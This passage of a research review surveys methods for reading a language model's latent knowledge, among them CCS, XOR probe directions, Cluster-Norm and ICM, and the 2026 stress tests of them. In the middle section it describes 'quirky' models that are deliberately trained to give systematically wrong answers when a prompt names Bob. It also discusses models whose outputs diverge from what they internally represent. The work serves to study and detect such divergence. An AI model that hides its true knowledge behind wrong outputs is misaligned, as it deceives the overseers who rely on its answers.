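The feature that CCS was supposed to find has the same form as the distractor. "The sentiment is positive" is true of a positive review and false of a negative one, and the reverse holds for "The sentiment is negative". The truth of the text is therefore "the review is positive" XOR "the text gives the negative answer". Shah pointed out that it was unclear how more normalisation could remove the distractor without also removing the feature CCS was supposed to find.

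However, his explanation requires the model's activations to already contain a separate direction for the XOR, which is surprising. A linear probe cannot calculate an XOR from the two properties alone. If it has one weight for "Banana" and another for the negative answer, the scores of the first and fourth rows in the table have the same total as those of the second and third, so the first and fourth cannot both be higher than the second and third.

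Shah suggested that a direction for the XOR of two properties might be useful to a model. If the activations also contain a direction for each property, later layers can obtain any yes-or-no combination of the two with a weighted sum. He thought this might happen in other contexts too, but called that speculation. Varma later told Filan that he found it less confusing to think of "entanglements". When the model processes an answer, its computation depends on the preceding text, which can include a stray word as well as the review.

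### Marks's experiments

Marks thought it would be shocking if language models generally represented XORs of unrelated features, and in January 2024 he published experiments meant to prove Shah wrong. He used Meta's LLaMA-2-13B model and short true or false statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", along with their negations. He put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then used labels to train probes on the activations at the final full stop.

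A linear probe could detect whether exactly one of "starts with Alice" and "contains the word 'not'" was true of a statement (the XOR of the two), although Marks could see no use the model had for this information. He then split the statements into negated and non-negated groups and subtracted each group's average activation from the activations in that group, much as CCS does with its two kinds of text. This stopped probes from detecting "not", but they could still detect the XOR. He got similar results with the names at the end, and with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". In every case he tried, the probes for XORs had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. He concluded that Shah had been right.

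This supports Shah's account of the banana result, though indirectly, since Marks used a different model and labelled probes. One commenter got a different result from an internal model with "Alice" or "Bob" in front of Amazon reviews. Probes for the name and for the sentiment were over 90% accurate, but probes for their XOR reached at most 75%. A probe can reach 75% without an XOR direction by detecting whether at least one of the properties holds, which matches the XOR in three of the four cases.

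Marks also checked whether XORs appear by chance in any large network. He shuffled the numbers within the weights of LLaMA-2-13B, which destroyed what the model had learned but kept some of its statistical properties. Probes could still detect the name and the word "not", but they detected the XOR of the two no better than the 75% baseline. This suggests that XOR directions result from something the model learns in training. Three months later, Filan asked whether an untrained network would also yield a banana probe. Varma thought it was plausible but had not checked, and Marks's result is evidence against it.

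### Why probes still generalise

If models represent XORs everywhere, it is hard to see why ordinary probes work as well as they do. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for truth only on statements that start with "Alice:". For these statements, "true" and "true XOR starts with Bob" always have the same value, so the probe should use the directions for both. For statements that start with "Bob:", the two values are always opposite. If the two directions are equally strong, they cancel out and the probe does no better than chance.

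Marks did not find this. His truth probe, trained only on the "Alice:" statements, worked well on the "Bob:" ones. It did much worse on negated statements when he trained it on plain ones. Levinstein and Herrmann had found something similar with their labelled probes.

Shah's explanation was that the XOR directions are weaker. If the truth direction is twice as strong as the XOR direction, a probe that weights each direction by its strength gives 4 points for truth and 1 for the XOR. True "Alice:" statements then score 5 and false ones 0, so the cut-off is 2.5. True "Bob:" statements score 4 and false ones 1. The gap shrinks from 5 to 3, but the probe still classifies every statement correctly. Marks's data fitted this explanation. The word "not" and the name showed up along the first and third directions of greatest variation, but their XOR became visible only from about the sixth.

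A weak XOR could have dominated the banana experiment, probably because contrast pairs and normalisation remove stronger features. "Banana" is the same in both texts of a pair, so it cannot distinguish them, and normalisation removes the answer word. The remaining features are mostly combinations of the answer with something else, including the banana XOR and truth. Shah guessed that without normalisation, nearly all of the experiments would have produced probes that only detected the answer word.

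Later work suggests some reasons why XORs might be weaker. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that when a network learns an easy feature and a harder one together, the easy one accounts for much more of the variation in the activations, partly because the network learns it first. A harder feature can also be computed in several ways, as an XOR can be computed as "at least one but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". *Representation biases* (2025) adds that this variety spreads the feature over more dimensions, so less of the variation comes directly from the feature itself.

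There are also theories of why the XORs are there at all. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, proved that in a wide enough layer with random weights, a linear probe can approximately detect whether any two features are both present, as long as only a few features are present at once. This is enough for XOR as well, because for two features $a$ and $b$ with values 0 or 1,

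$$a \oplus b = a + b - 2\,(a \wedge b)$$

where $\oplus$ stands for XOR and $\wedge$ for "and". Hänni and colleagues suggested that this could explain Marks's finding without the model ever using the XORs. They also warned that detecting a concept with a probe is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. Their explanation is hard to square with Marks's shuffled model, in which the XOR was not detectable. However, the theorem is about a single wide layer, and a shuffled language model may not meet its conditions.

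In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a small network to detect every pair among 100 features, with three present at a time. The network spread each calculation over all its neurons, and XORs could also be read linearly from the same neurons, though this needed larger weights. When Newgas grouped the neurons by how they responded to the two features, the largest combined weight was about 13 for the XOR and 4 for a single feature. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so it would tend to favour the single feature. This could explain why XORs are detectable but rarely mislead an ordinary probe, although a toy network is limited evidence about a language model.

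None of this settled what happens in LLaMA-2-13B. Marks favored the idea that probes reconstruct an XOR from many weak signals, but he found it surprising that this would give nearly perfect accuracy. The number of possible combinations also troubled him, since ten features have 45 XORs of two features but 1,013 XORs of two or more. Shah thought that models probably represent mostly the pairs, because larger combinations are less useful and less likely to arise by accident.

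Marks thought his view of CCS depended a lot on how often such combinations cause trouble in practice, and he would feel better about it if they turned out to be harmless. He expected researchers might be able to deal with features such as "true according to Alice", but not with arbitrary combinations of every feature in a model. Shah still liked linear probes and contrast pairs, but he would almost always use them with labels, because he saw no good reason to expect unsupervised methods to work better.

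## Whether other unsupervised methods can find a model's own knowledge

Farquhar and colleagues reported in their Alignment Forum post that their opinion of CCS had fallen. In a poll, five of the six authors saw a more than 95% chance that CCS would not directly help anyone carry out an alignment strategy. For consistency-based unsupervised methods in general, the figure was only 70%. They also returned to their earlier view of ELK, that a full solution is somewhere between "very very difficult" and "approximately impossible", though partial solutions may be within reach.

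The theorems and the banana experiment support the first claim. They support the second less, because someone might find a better loss. For the second claim, Farquhar and colleagues relied mostly on an argument about what a very capable model has to represent.

### How many truth-like features a model has

They expected that a model powerful enough to run a superintelligent agent would also simulate many other agents, and would represent their beliefs much as it represents its own. If so, each set of beliefs is about as consistent as the model's own, and a consistency test cannot pick out the right one. The simulated agents need not be human. Burns's test with questions that people cannot answer might rule out "what a human would say", but not what a simulated superhuman agent would say. The hardest case is a near-copy of the model that is wrong about the point in question. A model might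 well represent such a copy, because it is useful to reason about what would follow if you were wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues admitted that they had no solid evidence for this. They found it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge differently from other agents' beliefs. A method would then have to look for that difference, but they had tried and failed to think of a way to do so.

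Burns expected only a handful of truth-like features, but a commenter on his essay described how there could be vastly more. Suppose that a model's activations have one coordinate for each of $d$ facts. Asserting fact $i$ puts 1 in coordinate $i$, denying it puts −1 there, and the rest are 0. A probe whose weights $w_1, \dots, w_d$ are each 1 or −1, in any pattern, scores the assertion of fact $i$ as $w_i$ and its denial as $-w_i$, so it is perfectly consistent on every fact. There are $2^d$ such probes, one for every possible set of answers.

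The commenter thought this encoding unlikely, but suspected that models group facts, for instance by putting together those that Democrats believe and Republicans don't. Ten groups that a probe can flip independently already give 1,024 candidates, and Burns thought that up to that many would make little difference. With a hundred groups, identifying the right candidate would take about 100 bits. That isn't many labels, but they would have to come from questions on which the candidates disagree, including some that people cannot answer. All this depends on how real models store facts, which the argument does not establish.

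Another reader objected to the idea of a model's "own" knowledge. Chinchilla learned only to predict human text, so on this view it contains only simulated people. The nearest thing to a belief of its own would be a kind of average human opinion, before the model adjusts it to the context. Separate beliefs might appear only after developers train the model to play a consistent assistant. If this is right, no method could have found Chinchilla's own beliefs. But this is not a defense of CCS. Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that even someone who only wants true predictions has to choose between simulated agents that predict different things.

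### What would change the critics' minds

Farquhar and colleagues named three findings that would make them substantially more hopeful about unsupervised methods based on consistency:

1. A demonstration, from the model's internal workings, that an agent's own knowledge is encoded differently from simulated knowledge.
2. An unsupervised loss whose logical structure gives a strong argument that it will identify the agent's own knowledge.
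3. An objective way to tell whether the agent's own knowledge is among the features that a method has recovered.

High accuracy on a benchmark satisfies none of these, since a simulated agent that mostly agrees with the human raters would score just as well. The third was a major part of their disagreement with Burns, because they thought he had given no evidence that any feature CCS found was the model's own knowledge.

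LessWrong, the Alignment Forum's sister site, added the post to its recommended posts, with a note calling it "quite crucial evidence" on how promising CCS was. In January 2024, a researcher reviewed Burns's essay there in light of the follow-up work. The reviewer credited Burns with bringing unsupervised knowledge discovery to a wider audience and trying it when others were sceptical, but found the results somewhat overstated and plain CCS not especially promising. The reviewer had not fully worked through the two theorems, and relied more on the evidence that contrast pairs accounted for most of CCS's performance.

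### Models trained to give wrong answers

The critics had also asked for better test cases. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built some in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by deliberately training models to give wrong answers. They trained a separate copy of each of eight language models on each of twelve sets of questions, 96 copies in all. Each copy learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned Bob. In the addition task, for example, the copy learned to accept a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit was one too high.

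Mallen and colleagues mainly tested whether a probe trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions could find the right answers to the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured the chance that a probe scores a true statement above a false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts got 0.53, and one trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts got 0.87. The best supervised probe, which also used contrast pairs, closed 75% of the gap between these two scores. CCS and PCA each closed 54%.

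So the correct answer often stays readable while the model outputs a wrong one, and unsupervised probes can find it. Another advantage of CCS was that its probes rarely switched to Bob's answers, whereas supervised probes sometimes did in the later layers. But when Mallen and colleagues trained the unsupervised probes on all the questions, as their inventors intended, CCS closed only 15% of the gap and PCA 36%. The main advantage of needing no labels is being able to train on hard questions, but doing so here made the probes worse. CCS was also sensitive to wording. On Mistral 7B, it closed 67% of the gap when all questions followed one template and none when they followed a mixture, while the best supervised probe's performance barely changed.

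This result is relevant to the first condition but does not meet it. Alice is also a character, and her answers happen to be right, so a probe that finds them has not separated the model's knowledge from a simulated agent's. In the reverse test, probes trained on Bob's answers did not switch to the model's output in Alice's prompts either, which suggests that Bob's errors remain readable while Alice is answering.

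### Removing the distractors

Rohin Shah had doubted that more normalisation could remove the banana feature without also removing truth. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, found a way that often works. They first average the two activations of each contrast pair. The answer word and the truth of the text differ between the two halves, so they should roughly cancel out, while "Banana" appears in both and remains. They then cluster the pairs by these averages and normalise each cluster separately in the usual way.

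In the "Banana" cluster, the XOR that misled CCS is 1 for every "positive" text and 0 for every "negative" one. It has become the same thing as the answer word, and subtracting the averages removes both. Truth still varies within each half of the cluster, so it survives. On Mistral 7B the accuracies were:

| Test | CCS | CCS, clustered | PCA | PCA, clustered | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
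| Random words | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| Common misconceptions, default prompt | 66% | 65% | 66% | 66% | 81% |
| Common misconceptions, "professor" prompt | 76% | 76% | 79% | 79% | 81% |

The last two rows show problems that the repair does not fix. The unsupervised probes still depend on how the prompt frames the question, and Laurito and colleagues wrote that their method does not separate a model's knowledge from simulated knowledge. Shah's worry also still partly applies. If the clusters separated positive reviews from negative ones, truth would coincide with the answer word inside each cluster, and normalisation would remove the information about truth. The method works only if the cluster averages carry no information about the right answer. Laurito and colleagues thought this held in practice but wanted more checks.

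Their results also weaken the 2023 evidence a little. Across six models, Alice's opinion often interfered with the ordinary probes, but less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, and on Mistral 7B only a few CCS runs learned to detect her opinion. They could not reproduce one of the DBpedia results on any of the three models they tried.

### Labels that predict each other

A more ambitious successor came from a team that included Burns, Marks and Roger. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which uses the model's predictions instead of a probe. It looks for a set of true/false labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

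$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\bigl(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples}\bigr) - I(D)$$

where $P$ is the model's probability for a label after seeing the others in its prompt, $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The search starts from about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, so as not to get stuck. Wen and colleagues then trained the model further on the labels it had produced:

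| Task | ICM | Training on supplied labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

The comparison somewhat favors ICM, since CCS only reads an unchanged model. A more interesting test was to guess whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post. People were right 60% of the time and ICM about 80%, as often as a model trained on the correct answers. This is closer to what Burns had hoped for, because the labels were better than people could have supplied.

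Wen and colleagues accepted the criticism that many prominent features satisfy simple consistency checks, and presented mutual predictability as their answer. But it does not satisfy the second condition, because the score is high for any single concept that the model understands well, including "what most people believe". For example, when they defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing, because the model has no reason to connect the sun with quality. ICM finds a concept that is salient to the model, and on these benchmarks that was usually the right one.

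*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a January 2026 follow-up by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, made the ICM results look less remarkable. On GSM8K and Alpaca, taking the model's plain answers, resolving the contradictions and training on the result came close to matching ICM. On TruthfulQA, the consistency check used information from the answer key about which answers to a question share the same label, so one obviously false answer could give away the others. On the blog posts, the model got about 75% with no examples, ten points more than Wen and colleagues had reported. Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the original settings, the accuracy of its labels on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to 46%, and someone without the correct answers would not have known when to stop.

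The newest result fits the many-agents argument rather well, although Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) don't make the connection. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, they used ICM to infer the opinions of particular groups. Given only a group's name, such as Democrats or Republicans, the method produced labels that let a model predict that group's answers to new survey questions with 81.9% accuracy, compared with 81.0% when the model used the group's real answers. With equally accurate but less coherent labels, the model's accuracy was about eight points lower. The gains were uneven, with no significant improvement for political independents.

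Coherence therefore helps to recover the views of whichever group the prompt names. This is useful for getting a model to represent different people, but less useful for finding the model's own knowledge, because nobody knows what to put in the prompt to name the model itself.

### The 2026 stress tests

Most of these successes came from datasets with no strong distractor, about as many true as false examples, and a right answer to every question. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed each of these conditions in turn. They tested versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had not been trained as chatbots, mostly the one with 8 billion parameters.

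Their prompting methods included asking the model directly and "bootstrapping", which puts the model's earlier answers into the prompt as examples. Bootstrapping is a stand-in for ICM that takes less compute. Their probes included CCS, PCA and an "easy-to-hard" probe, which was trained on labelled simple statements about which of two numbers is larger. They also tried two new methods. One combined the CCS loss with labelled easy questions. The other pooled 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that at least one tracked the truth, and weighted them by how well they agreed with each other or performed on easy questions.

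Each example in the first dataset was a GSM8K problem with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the task was to say which was better. Canavan and colleagues added a distractor, a line in which the user reports a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than five points when one solution had odd punctuation, and less than two with a change of tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model. This is plausible, but the main evidence for it is the drop in accuracy that it is supposed to explain. Laurito and colleagues' clustering hardly helped CCS or PCA here.

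Two other datasets, one of political statements from a fact-checking site and one of comments on news sites, contained distractors that nobody had deliberately added. When the prompt asked whether a political statement was factually correct, every method except the pooled PCA probes gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping gave answers that matched general toxicity at least as well as they matched sexual explicitness.

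These results are better evidence than "Banana" and "Shed" because real data contain distractors like these. But a small model may not know whether a politician's obscure claim is true, which could also explain the political result. This explanation is less likely to apply to the comments, because the text itself shows whether a comment is explicit.

CCS and PCA should fail on unbalanced data. Someone looking for rare falsehoods will have mostly true examples to train on. If the solutions in the training set are all correct or all wrong, truth coincides with the answer word, so normalisation should remove both.

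This prediction held only partly on GSM8K. CCS and PCA did much worse with only correct solutions than on balanced data, but as well or better with only incorrect ones. The second result surprised Canavan and colleagues. Perhaps incorrect solutions vary more in how wrong they look, so some variation along the direction of truth remains after the averages are removed, but nobody has tested this.

**Questions with no factual answer.** The last dataset mixed GSM8K solutions with political value judgements, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the maths and noncommittal about the politics. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

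$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

where $G$ stands for the scores on maths and $P$ for those on politics, each with its variance and its mean $\mu$. If the two sets of scores have the same mean and spread, the result is 50%. If the political scores have the same mean but a third of the spread, it is 90%. No method without labels for the task reached 60%, though some were good at the maths.

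CCS failed by learning to tell maths from politics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter version of the paper, reports that bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. A supervised probe trained to score the political claims at 0.5 did well, so the model's activations contained the information needed to do this.

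Neither new method was reliable. Pooling PCA probes avoided the distractor in the political statements but not the one in the news comments. The easy-to-hard probe, which uses labels from easy questions, also picked up the distractors, so the problem is not limited to unsupervised methods, and adding such labels may not be enough to fix it.

The study has limits that matter for the 70% figure. Canavan and colleagues tested no method that trains the model itself, so they did not test the full form of ICM. They did not let the models reason before answering, and they used Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024. Their mixture of maths and politics, which they acknowledged is artificial, made it easy for CCS to sort examples by where they came from. They also did not try richer consistency requirements or models that deliberately interfere with the probing.

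The researchers also did not test whether a probe had found the model's own knowledge or a simulated agent's, so the first and third conditions remain unmet. None of the methods they tried came with the kind of argument that the second condition requires. As with the TruthfulQA prompts in 2023, the researchers could detect the failures only because they knew the answers.
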